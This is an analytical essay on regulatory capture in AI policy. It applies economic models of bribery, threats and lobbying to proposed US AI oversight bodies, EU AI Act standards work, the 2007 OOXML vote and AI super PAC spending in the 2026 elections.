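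Yildirim (2016), in *A Capture Theory of Committees*, is more optimistic and argues that committees may exist partly because they make capture more expensive, and that the best committee size grows with the outsider's stake. This partly agrees with Dal Bó, who also finds that the cost rises with the number of votes needed when an outsider can offer only simple payments for votes. The results differ mainly in whether anyone can make a believable promise about decisive votes.

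Such promises are probably rare, since they would be hard to explain to five people without one reporting it. A milder version needs no promise. Suppose a member of a standards committee dislikes a test that large developers favour but expects it to pass anyway. Opposing it would achieve nothing and might annoy a future client, so the member goes along. If most members reason this way, a test that the majority dislikes can pass without anyone paying for it. Higher pay might not help much. An earlier version of *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2000) suggests that it can protect a single official but may not protect a committee.

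### The proposed ten-person board

On 29 September 2026, the day he signed the accord with developers, President Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. The Straits Times reports that he named no possible members. He does not appear to have created the board by early December.

Five days later Trump announced a different body, the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the director of national intelligence as its leader, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office as members. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds the vice president and the treasury secretary. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence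 Force*, reports that the Force answers to the President and his chief of staff and has no statutory authority.

Dal Bó's result has little bearing on a body like this. It applies when a vote decides the outcome, but the President can ignore the Force's recommendations. A developer would gain more by persuading the President directly or by shaping the advice that reaches him.

Some developers are already well placed to do the latter. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force also agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. MeriTalk lists founders or chief executives of Meta, Google and Nvidia among Trump's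 appointees to that council, so three of the six companies that signed the accord have a leader on the body that will assess the risks. Membership requires mostly time from them. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that no new laws or rules were discussed at the Force's first meeting, so the study may be its most important early product.

If Trump does create the ten-person board, its vulnerability to capture will depend on details he has not given. Under simple majority rule, a proposal would need six votes. If four members refused payment, a developer would need all six of the others, and a fifth refusal would block the proposal. Publishing the votes would expose members to criticism for siding with industry, which would raise the price of a vote, but it would also let whoever paid them check that they had kept the bargain. If the board could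 only advise, a majority would be worth less to a developer.

Its membership could matter more than any of these rules. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security assembled an advisory board on AI safety and security that included the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia (Fortune, 2024). Dal Bó's model assumes that members dislike the outsider's proposal, but executives like these would often support what their companies wanted without any payment. The outsider could also be the executive branch, which Dal Bó notes may be better placed than ordinary interest groups to influence a voting body. A President who could appoint and dismiss all ten members could offer rewards that no developer could match.

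## Transaction costs, and influence through information and standards work

A firm and an official who both want a corrupt bargain may still fail to make one, because no court would enforce it and either side could cheat. Transaction costs are the expense of finding a partner, agreeing on terms and making sure both sides do what they agreed. In an illegal trade, these costs can exceed the payment.

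Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, review political scientists' explanations of why such deals would hold. One is that interest groups support the same politicians for many years, so whoever cheats loses future business. Stratmann suggested a quicker method, in which a group pays some money before a vote and more after seeing how the legislator voted. He found that farm groups did give shortly before and after important votes, but the sums were tiny. He estimated that an extra $180 during the debate on the 1985 farm bill, the one with the sugar amendment, was enough to buy a vote. That price is so low that it is doubtful legislators were selling their votes, and Hall and Deardorff remark that they would have been all but giving them away.

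A go-between whom both sides know can reduce the mistrust. But the go-between takes a share of the money, might keep all of it and claim to have passed it on, and is one more person who could talk to a prosecutor.

### The price of a deal and the cost of a result

Mistrust lowers the maximum a firm will offer, and it can also make getting the result cost far more than the price of the deal. In the earlier illustration, the official's floor price was $150,000, the official got 30 cents of value from each dollar, and one favour in five was delivered and lasted. Suppose also that a go-between keeps half the money, and that each deal carries a 5 per cent chance of costing the firm $1 billion in penalties and lost business.

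| What the figure includes | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value that the official receives | $150,000 |
| The firm's outlay without a go-between | $500,000 |
| The firm's outlay with a go-between | $1 million |
| Outlay per lasting favour, at five deals for each one | $5 million |
| Outlay and expected penalties per lasting favour | $255 million |

Each favour the firm actually got would cost it $255 million, 1,700 times the value the official received in any one deal. Bribery trials usually reveal only the payment, so prices taken from these trials can greatly understate what an outcome costs.

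With $1 billion at stake, the firm would still profit on average, so mistrust alone does not explain low spending. It could account for the sugar industry's return of $26,000 per dollar only if the industry had expected legislators to keep one promise in 26,000. Mistrust explains more when firms also fear punishment. If the firm in the illustration expected officials to keep fewer than one promise in 20, its expected gain would be less than its expected penalties of $50 million, and it would not deal at any price.

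Lawful help avoids most of these costs. A developer that lends an agency an engineer or sends a legislator's office a draft clause makes no bargain that either side could break, needs no go-between, and does not risk prosecution. If $100,000 of staff time had the same one-in-five chance of producing the result, each result would cost $500,000 on average. But the developer cannot insist on anything in return, so this help works best on people already inclined to agree with it.

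### Help for legislators who already agree

Hall and Deardorff start from several findings that make little sense if lobbying is a way of buying or changing votes. Lobbyists seem to spend most of their time with legislators who already support them, and political action committees give the most to legislators who already agree with them. Legislators also welcome think tanks and public-interest groups that have no campaign money to offer, and sometimes seek them out.

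Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbying is mainly a subsidy. To influence policy, a legislator has to draft amendments, build coalitions and negotiate, and she has limited time for this. She also cares about several issues, some more than others. A lobbyist who supplies research, political intelligence and labour makes one of those issues easier for her to work on. Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant because it is useful only if the legislator adds her own effort.

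Suppose a legislator's office has 100 hours a month for new bills. A privacy bill would take 60 hours and an AI bill 80, and the legislator cares more about privacy, so the AI bill waits. A developer that likes the AI bill then supplies analysis that saves the office 50 hours. The two bills now take 90 hours, so the office can do both, even though the legislator hasn't changed her mind about either.

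At $200 an hour, the analysis costs the developer $10,000. It would cost the same whether the bill was worth $10 million or $10 billion to the developer, because the expense depends on analysts' wages. One would therefore expect low spending even if lobbying changes a good deal without any legislator selling a vote.

The subsidy has limits as a means of capture. It works only with a willing ally, and Hall and Deardorff think the conditions in which lobbyists try to change minds are relatively uncommon. Opponents can also offer it. An AI safety group with two good analysts can do for its allies what a developer's policy team does for its own, though a developer can usually afford more analysts.

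### Dependence on the firm for information

Regulators and test institutes need facts that only the developer has, so they depend on developers in a way that legislators mostly do not. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner coined the term "information capture" for a related problem, in which well-resourced participants gain an advantage in rule-making by submitting large volumes of technical material. An agency with three reviewers who each read 50 pages a day would need 40 working days to read a 6,000-page submission, and groups with fewer staff would drop out well before the end.

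A developer can also influence an overseer by withholding information. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the firm has to compensate the agency for concealing what it found. A developer that decides which test results the agency sees does not need the agency's cooperation, and withholding a result takes less work than explaining it. The agency may then reach a lenient conclusion in good faith.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) looked for signs of information capture in public comments on American AI policy. Federal agencies generally have to invite written comments before they make a rule, and they often ask for views earlier. The study covers 40 such consultations by ten agencies and 2,664 substantial comments. The researchers used a language model to extract every source the comments cited, then compared types of commenter.

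Businesses were the largest group, but they cited less evidence than any other type of organisation. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society, government bodies and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which usually speak for the same firms, cited legal sources more than three times as often. Some firms may therefore leave it to their associations to make arguments backed by sources.

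These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with evidence through public comments. They are less informative about the information that matters most in AI, because a developer's description of its own unpublished tests adds no citation, however much weight the agency gives it. Tran and colleagues did not measure whether any comment changed a rule, and many of the consultations have not led to a rule. They also note that industry has large advantages in other settings, such as the media, lobbying and congressional hearings.

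Tran and colleagues review research on other American rules, and the findings are mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and others found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two thirds of the agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text, and Love argues that agencies often acknowledge comments to protect a rule in court. An agency may therefore quote an AI developer's comment at length without having changed the binding text in response.

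### Two studies of influence on AI policy

In a 2024 study, Wei and colleagues interviewed policy experts about how industry influences American AI policy. The channels they identified include agenda-setting (shaping what policymakers discuss), information management (shaping what they learn), universities, the media, and the status that officials attach to people from leading companies. Companies can use all of these channels without paying an official.

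*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 conference paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, examines news coverage for mechanisms of regulatory capture. The team listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, based on earlier research and ten months of weekly discussions among seven experts. Two team members then read each of 100 articles and recorded which mechanisms it described, finding 249 instances. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and the evasion or contentious interpretation of existing law. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 of the articles.

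The counts depend heavily on which articles the team read. Twenty-five came from the experts' collection of articles about capture, and the other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles in the experts' collection but only 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. The counts also depend on the two readers' judgement. Before they discussed their answers, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

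Neither method can establish that industry caused a decision. An expert can report that developers set the agenda without knowing what the agenda would otherwise have been. A news article in which an executive complains about red tape counts as an instance whether or not any official was persuaded, though by Carpenter and Moss's test it would not be evidence of capture. Birhane and colleagues accept this and say their study does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. News coverage is also a poor guide to the slow technical work that produces much of the detail of European AI regulation, because journalists seldom follow it.

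### Standards under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to choose staff, but it leaves much of the technical detail to standards. The European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. The Commission then checks whether a finished standard accurately reflects the Act and, if so, lists it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

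Listing gives a voluntary standard a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that a provider following it meets the requirements it covers unless they can show otherwise. A firm that complies in some other way has to prove that its method is good enough. The wording of a standard can therefore matter nearly as much as the wording of the Act, and far fewer people argue over it.

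The first of these standards, EN 18286, sets out how AI providers should organise quality management. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that the Commission listed it on 14 October. The standards on high-risk systems matter less for the most advanced general-purpose models, which have a separate code of practice. Following that code does not give providers a presumption of conformity.

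National standards bodies send the experts who do most of JTC 21's work. According to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, 17 other organisations have partner or liaison status and can comment on drafts. They include the European Trade Union Confederation, the consumer body ANEC and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC's experts with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. A European Ombudsman case file describes a complainant who questioned the Commission about transparency rules at CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on JTC 21. These questions suggest that the committee's work is hard for outsiders to observe, though they are not evidence of capture.

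A seat on a standards committee costs little in fees. In Sweden in 2007, a small company paid 17,000 kronor, or about $2,500, to join the national standards institute and one of its working groups. Staff time costs much more. If an expert costs an employer €200,000 a year and spends a fifth of the year on a committee, that time costs €40,000 a year, or €120,000 over three years of drafting. A large developer would hardly notice that sum, but a consumer group might have to give up another campaign to pay it.

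### Late standards and later deadlines

The committee fell behind schedule. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) announced that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, to make the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. The law firm CMS reports that the measures also cut the number of stages before publication, and that several committee members warned of damage to consensus. A smaller group gives anyone seeking influence fewer people to persuade. Choosing its members from experts who were already active also favours organisations that could afford to take part from the start.

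The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, giving late standards and the late creation of national authorities among its reasons. The requirements were due to apply to uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026. They will now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

A 16-month delay is worth €8 million to a provider that would spend €6 million a year on compliance. That is 200 times the annual cost of the seat in the example. This gives firms a motive to slow a committee down, but it is not evidence that any firm did. The subject is new and the Commission asked for a great deal at once, which could also explain the delay. Some firms also wanted the standards early, because uncertainty costs them money too.

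### The Swedish vote on OOXML

An older case is better evidence of what happens when a company has a strong interest in a standard. In 2007 Microsoft wanted the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt Office Open XML (OOXML), the file format of its Office programs. ISO had already adopted a rival format, OpenDocument, and some governments were considering whether to require standard formats. National standards bodies vote on such proposals, and the Swedish Standards Institute (SIS) left its decision to a working group that any organisation could join for a fee.

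The group had discussed the format for six months and seemed likely to reject it. The Local's *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (2007) reported that more than 20 companies then joined in the last few days, many with strong links to Microsoft. Krantz, a Swedish critic of the decision, identified 18 of the newcomers as Microsoft partners. The group approved the format on 27 August by 25 votes to six, with three abstentions, according to The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (2007).

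BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007) reports 23 newcomers. If they all voted yes, the existing members split two in favour and six against. At the rates for small companies, 23 memberships would have cost about 390,000 kronor, or less than $60,000. However, SIS said that both sides had joined late, so the newcomers may not all have supported Microsoft.

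Reports differ on what Microsoft offered. Computer Sweden, as quoted by The Local, described an e-mail telling partners that Microsoft expected them to join and vote yes. The partners would pay their own fees and later receive "market assistance" and extra support. *Open XML*, a post by a Microsoft manager, said that an employee had sent the e-mail to two partners and told them within hours to disregard it. The post added that Microsoft had informed SIS and that the e-mail had not affected the vote. According to BetaNews, a second manager told Computerworld that the offer had included money but implied that none had been paid. Microsoft also said that its competitor IBM had been urging organisations to take part.

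SIS annulled the vote within days, saying that one member had voted twice, and abstained at ISO. It did not cite the e-mail or the late arrivals, since its rules allowed anyone to join at the last minute. It later changed the rules to require members to take part in the work before they could vote.

The Swedish campaign would have achieved little even if the vote had stood. ISO's rules required approval from two thirds of the participating members that voted, and in September 2007 only 17 of 32 approved, or 53 per cent. Swedish approval would have raised that to 55 per cent at most. Edge (2007) argued in *OOXML loses a battle* that the abstention still helped Microsoft, because Sweden would otherwise have voted no. But the format failed anyway, and a Swedish no would only have made the defeat larger.

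ISO approved Microsoft's standard the following spring. Enough countries had changed their votes after a meeting in Geneva to deal with 3,500 comments from national bodies. ISO (2008) reported that 75 per cent of participating members voted in favour and attributed the changed votes to revisions to the standard. Critics suspected pressure, and EDRi's *OOXML adopted as a new standard by ISO* reports that the European Commission questioned several national standards bodies about alleged irregularities. Four countries appealed without success.

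The Geneva meeting matches Wagner's information capture more closely than the Swedish vote does. The specification ran to about 6,000 pages, and delegates had five days to consider nearly 900 proposed changes. They discussed about a fifth and voted on the rest without discussion. Microsoft did not need to deceive anyone to benefit from this, because few national bodies had enough experts to check a document of that size.

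Under $60,000 in fees was enough to carry one national committee's vote for a few days. The international standard took more than two years of documentation, revisions and campaigning in dozens of countries, and it cost far more, so the price of a vote was a very poor guide to the total cost.

### Expertise and consensus

Standards bodies can reasonably reply to worries about industry influence that companies send people for their expertise. A committee without anyone who had built an AI system might write tests that do not work or that measure the wrong thing. Companies also disagree with one another, and a developer that proposed a test only its own products could pass would meet resistance from every competitor on the committee.

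Consensus rules strengthen the reply. Standards bodies generally define consensus as the absence of sustained opposition on important points, so a determined minority can hold up a text it dislikes. In Dal Bó's model, too, a firm that needs every vote must pay far more than one that needs a majority. The OOXML case gives the argument some support. Open membership and majority voting made the Swedish group easy to flood, but ISO's higher threshold and many voting countries made that one success almost worthless.

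But these protections work best against a single firm. Competitors have no reason to object to a test that is cheaper for all of them. Any resistance would have to come from unions, consumer groups or public researchers, who have fewer experts and cannot attend every meeting.

The argument for relying on developers' expertise is strongest where nobody else has the knowledge. Auditors and academics could supply the knowledge for much of JTC 21's work, such as quality management and record-keeping, if somebody paid for their time. The committee has to rely on developers where only they have run the relevant tests, and then it matters whether they must show their data or can just report their conclusions.

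### AI tools and the cost of taking part

AI tools could change who can do this kind of work. A language model can summarise a long draft standard, find the clauses that affect a particular group and write a documented response in an afternoon. Tran and colleagues did not study whether commenters used such tools, but their data suggest who would gain. They collected 13,698 comments and set aside 10,452 because the files were shorter than two pages and unlikely to contain much of substance. Individuals wrote about 80 per cent of the comments set aside. People who now send a one-paragraph complaint have the most to gain from help turning it into an argument with evidence.

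Suppose a well-researched comment takes 40 hours at $150 an hour, and AI tools cut the time to four hours. A small group with $6,000 could then answer ten consultations instead of one. A large developer that already answered all 40 consultations would have no more to answer, but its bill would fall from $240,000 to $24,000. The small group would gain more in written consultations, but the developer could spend the $216,000 it saved on meetings and committee work, where AI tools make less difference.

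Making comments easier to write also creates work for the agencies that have to read them. At present, a long comment full of citations suggests that somebody put effort into it. If anyone can produce one in minutes, agencies will need other ways to tell which comments deserve attention. Earlier research found that mass campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules, and their comments are often easy to recognise because they are nearly identical. Tran and colleagues removed comments that were more than 90 per cent alike, but a campaign could now use a model to word each one differently. Information capture would then be possible for anyone with a subscription to a model, and the companies with the most to lose from a rule would have the strongest reason to try it.

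Agencies can use the same tools to read comments. Tran and colleagues had one model extract the citations from all 2,664 comments and another identify sources that simpler methods could not classify. When they checked 623 of the second model's confident answers by hand, 620 were right. A regulator could use similar methods to find the few comments that contain new evidence, or to see which organisations mainly cite themselves. In the study, 38 organisations accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations, and these included more civil society groups than businesses.

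AI tools do not give a small group scarce advantages such as unpublished test results, long relationships with officials or a vote on a committee. Developers have more of these advantages, which are likely to matter more as good written arguments become easier to produce. A consumer group could use a model to prepare detailed comments on every draft that JTC 21 circulates, but it would still need an expert at the meetings where the committee decides which comments to accept.

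## Public reaction, threats and AI election spending in 2026

Few voters follow a standards committee, so it suits the kind of disguised favour that Tullock thought politicians use to avoid a backlash. Suppose the near-empty bus routes in his example cost taxpayers $10 million a year, and $2 million of that reaches the drivers as extra income. In Tullock's lottery, two equal rivals would spend $1 million between them competing for the $2 million. They would spend $5 million if the prize were the full $10 million, but taxpayers lose $10 million in both cases.

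Fear of voters stops politicians from granting some favours at any price. Legislators who openly exempted the largest AI developers from a safety law would have to defend the exemption at the next election, so most might refuse whatever the industry offered. But the same fear shifts influence towards decisions that voters don't notice, such as the wording of a test. In trade policy, for example, a direct subsidy helps an industry more efficiently than a tariff, but politicians often prefer the tariff because the subsidy appears in the government's budget.

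Public attention can change both prices in the bargain described earlier, in which the official's floor was $150,000 and the firm's ceiling was $60 million. If journalists began to follow the decision and the chance of detection rose from 5 to 50 per cent, the floor would rise to $1.05 million, still far below the ceiling. But attention also makes it more likely that somebody will reverse the favour. If the chance that the favour was delivered and lasted also fell from 20 to 0.2 per cent, the ceiling would drop to $600,000, below the new floor, and no price would suit both sides.

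The economist Gary Becker was more optimistic about political competition than Tullock. He argued that taxes and subsidies waste resources, so taxpayers lose more than a dollar for each dollar a favoured group gains and have the stronger reason to fight. His argument implies that the empty buses should not survive. Toke Aidt later objected that this works only if every group is organised, and that taxpayers have a reason to stay passive. Tullock's account seems the better guide to technical AI policy, where most of the people affected are neither organised nor aware that anyone is making a decision.

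The evidence for Tullock's account is mostly indirect. Hillman and Ursprung cite studies of African autocracies where rulers hand out money openly, as one would expect when voters cannot punish rulers for it. An autocrat who wanted to please bus drivers could just raise their pay. But these countries differ from democracies in many other ways, and nobody has good data on how much people spend seeking favours in either kind of country.

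### Why a threat can cost less than a payment

A politician who fears voters also has reason to fear anyone who can turn voters against her. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models interest groups that can punish officials as well as pay them. The title means "silver or lead", the choice between a bribe and a bullet that Colombian drug cartels gave judges, but the model also covers lawsuits and smear campaigns, including negative advertising.

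In the model, an official who grants the favour receives a bribe b and bears a cost c, which covers conscience and the risk of detection. An official who refuses suffers a punishment p. The smallest bribe that works is therefore

b = c − p

If granting the favour costs the official $150,000 and refusing it would bring $100,000 worth of harm, a payment of $50,000 is enough. If the harm reached $150,000, the group would not have to pay anything. Dal Bó and colleagues note that this may help explain Tullock's puzzle, since officials under threat sell favours cheaply.

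Threatening legislators is cheaper than paying them only if most of them give in, because a group has to pay every legislator it wins over but carries out its threat only against those who defy it. Suppose a group could win over 100 legislators for $50,000 each, or $5 million in total. It could instead threaten each of them with a $1 million advertising campaign. If two defied it, carrying out the threat would cost $2 million. If ten did, it would cost $10 million, which is more than the payments would have cost.

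Threats can also work on officials who would never take a bribe. In an earlier model, *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003), honest politicians who want to be re-elected sometimes choose bad policies because a pressure group can harass them. The group pays them nothing, so a register of payments would not reveal its influence. Dal Bó and Di Tella suggest that the public may be better off electing "strong" leaders and ignoring negative reports about politicians' private lives, because both make harassment less effective.

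### Money held back for an opponent

Campaign money can work as a threat without anyone breaking the law. A candidate cares about the gap between her own advertising and her opponent's, so $10,000 for the opponent hurts her about as much as $10,000 of her own would help. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) builds a model on this symmetry.

In their example, a group gives $2,000 to the stronger candidate and would give her opponent $10,000 if she refused to support its policy. Agreeing is worth as much to her as a plain gift of $12,000. The weaker candidate also has a reason to agree, because he would be $8,000 worse off if he refused and his rival got $10,000 instead of $2,000. The group spends $2,000 and gets both candidates' support, which would have cost $20,000 in ordinary contributions.

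Chamon and Kaplan apply the idea to the sugar industry in 1998, when federal support was worth about $1 billion a year to the industry, which gave $2.8 million over a two-year election cycle. Eleven of its PACs each held at least $10,000 in reserve, the most that one PAC could give a candidate. Together they could have threatened each of the 435 House winners with giving $110,000 to an opponent, or $48 million in all. Two years of support were worth about 700 times what the industry gave, but about 40 times the combined total of what it gave and what it could have threatened to give.

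However, the industry's 17 PACs had only $800,000 in reserve between them, enough to carry out the threat against about seven of the 435 House members. The threat could have worked on the whole House only if almost all members gave in, or if each feared being one of the seven.

The pattern of contributions fits the model, which predicts that groups interested in a single policy will not give to both candidates in a race and will give most to candidates who are sure to win. Chamon and Kaplan looked at House elections from 1984 to 1990 and separated out PACs that supported both parties. In close races, only 3.5 per cent of them gave to both candidates. These PACs gave easy winners about $182,000 on average and candidates in close races about $133,000. But a group that only wanted access to future legislators would also favour likely winners, so these figures do not show that anyone was making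 threats. Chamon and Kaplan acknowledge that explicit threats are hard to document.

The model also implies that contribution limits can reduce influence while increasing visible spending, because groups start to pay for support they used to get through threats. Lifting limits could have the opposite effect. In 2010, *Citizens United* and a related court decision made super PACs possible. These groups can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, so a large one might get more support while spending less.

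### Fairshake in 2024

The crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, showed how this could work. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes its model as building a large reserve, punishing candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules, and supporting allies and possible allies in both parties. Its best-known target was Sherrod Brown, a crypto critic who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. CryptoRank, a crypto data site, reports that he lost his Ohio seat after a $40 million campaign, and that candidates backed by Fairshake and its affiliates had won 52 of the first 57 races decided.

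Neither figure shows that Fairshake changed the results. Ohio had been moving towards the Republicans, so Brown might have lost anyway, and a group can achieve a high success rate by backing likely winners. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, the threat can work even if the spending didn't change those results, because other legislators only have to believe that opposing the industry could bring $40 million of advertising against them. In 2025 Congress passed a law the industry had wanted on stablecoins, a kind of crypto token. The new president also wanted it, so it is hard to say how much the threat contributed.

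This kind of threat weakens when a candidate defies it and wins. In March 2026 Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton in the Democratic primary for an Illinois Senate seat. Fortune (2026) reports that she won the nomination, so future targets now have her example as well as Brown's.

### Two AI networks

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, copied Fairshake's design and shares a strategist with it, according to independent researcher Molly White's publication Citation Needed. It started in August 2025 and wants light regulation under a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. The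 network denies that it opposes regulation, and said in a statement quoted in The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* that it stood for a "transparent, national AI framework".

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related non-profit, Public First Action, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections. This condition may have little effect on total election spending, because a gift for other work lets the non-profit spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Citation Needed notes that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would help its own business.

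Figures for the size of the networks vary by source. In April, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In July, Citation Needed counted $75.8 million in official filings for Leading the Future's three super PACs. Some of the difference may be held by an affiliated non-profit that does not have to name its donors. The larger figure may matter more as a threat, because legislators respond to what they think a group could spend.

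Both networks have one arm for each party, and their advertising is often about something other than AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, praised a Utah candidate for having "fought back against MAGA", while an advertisement in Texas called a Republican candidate a "MAGA warrior". This is close to Tullock's idea of disguise, because voters cannot tell from the slogans what the donors want, even though they can look up who paid for the advertisements.

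AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats by the end of the campaign, according to figures Stan reports from White's tracker. If a lighter national rule were worth $10 billion to the industry, this spending would be 0.8 per cent of that value, even counting the money spent on the other side. In NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, Alex Bores, a New York legislator whom Leading the Future opposed, compared $100 million of political spending to a venture capital investment with possible returns in the trillions.

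### The New York primary

Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, and was running for the Democratic nomination in the state's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. This was nearly all of the $8 million it had spent opposing candidates by July, according to Citation Needed. Also in New York, Think Big spent $1.1 million supporting the Democrat Ritchie Torres.

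Reports of the total spent on Bores range from about $21 million to more than $27 million, mainly because they count different groups. Sledge used federal election filings and counted only the two networks. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, also counted other committees that favoured AI safety.

| Groups counted | For Bores | Against Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
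| The two networks (Sledge) | About $13 million | About $8 million | $21.3 million |
| All AI-related super PACs (Rogelberg) | $19 million | $8 million | $27 million |

Earlier filings show that the extra money came from committees outside Public First's network. In early June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* listed $5.5 million in support of Bores, including about $2.5 million from two such committees, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC. Stan's figure of about $15 million for Public First alone is probably too high, because the network had spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats nationwide by July, including in other races.

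Timing explains some of the remaining confusion. Public First's Democratic arm reported a running total of about $3.9 million on 9 June, two weeks before the vote, in a *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (FEC, 2026). If the network finished at about $13 million, it spent roughly 70 per cent of that in the last two weeks, so any count from early June would have missed most of its spending.

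Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue the same agenda on AI. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either AI company. Citation Needed's tracker counts a race as a success for a group if the candidate it opposed loses. By that standard, Leading the Future succeeded in New York, even though Lasher's views on AI are similar to Bores's.

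The attack may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in this interpretation, and $19 million of supportive advertising would also have raised Bores's profile. Lasher also had advantages that had little to do with AI. He was already the favourite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support him.

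### The general election

The networks became much more cautious after the primaries, where they had spent $50.7 million, mostly in races whose outcome was in doubt. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

The most it spent on any competitive race was $4.8 million, which two of its super PACs used to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for a Senate seat in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". That race accounts for about 6 per cent of the final $79 million, so the 5 per cent figure probably excludes some late spending or relies on ratings that listed South Carolina as safe.

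On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. This suggests a bad night for the party more than a judgement on AI policy, since voters had no obvious reason to punish a Republican for taking help from the network that wanted stricter rules.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was plainly not working. The Campaign Legal Center's report *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) names him among the donors who together gave more than $180 million to industry groups before the election. His remark carries some weight because he was one of those donors, but he could judge only the visible results. He could not know how many legislators had dropped an AI bill for fear of being targeted as Bores was.

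### Three explanations

Public attention may have made open support less valuable, as Tullock would have expected. Candidates in New York, Utah and South Carolina made the money or the technology behind it a campaign issue, and the campaign finance experts Sledge interviewed thought the networks had retreated because the public had soured on AI. If support also gives an opponent something to attack, a group has to spend more for the same effect and may do better to stay out.

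But the retreat to safe seats is weaker evidence for this than it seems. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, groups that want to influence policy give to likely winners even when the public is not watching. A network that hopes to work with both parties also has a reason to avoid the races that decide which party controls Congress. Voters may not have cared enough about AI either, since Rogelberg cites research from the summer that ranked it 29th of 39 issues by importance, although it had risen faster than any other. Anger about data centres is easier to find in the results than anger about model testing or federal oversight.

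Rivalry between the networks explains less, at least in the results of individual races. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who leads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg in June that New York was the only race so far in which both networks had fought over the same candidate. Their spending could hardly have cancelled out in other races. Even in New York, the side that spent more than twice as much as the other lost, and a third candidate won.

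Rivalry may matter more to legislators deciding whether to sponsor a bill. After New York, a legislator could expect that an $8 million attack from one network might bring $13 million of help from the other, and the threat would then lose most of its force. But neither network could afford many such fights. Ten would have cost Leading the Future about $80 million, slightly more than its super PACs had raised by July, and Public First about $130 million. A legislator with less national attention than Bores could not count on such help.

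The remaining possibility is that the money deterred people in ways the election results can't show. Kovacevich thought both networks were partly signaling to other politicians. The results cover only people who ran for office, a few of whom defied the industry. They would leave out a state senator who read about the $8 million and decided to work on housing instead. If the threat works well, there will be fewer people like Bores to attack, and the networks will spend less.

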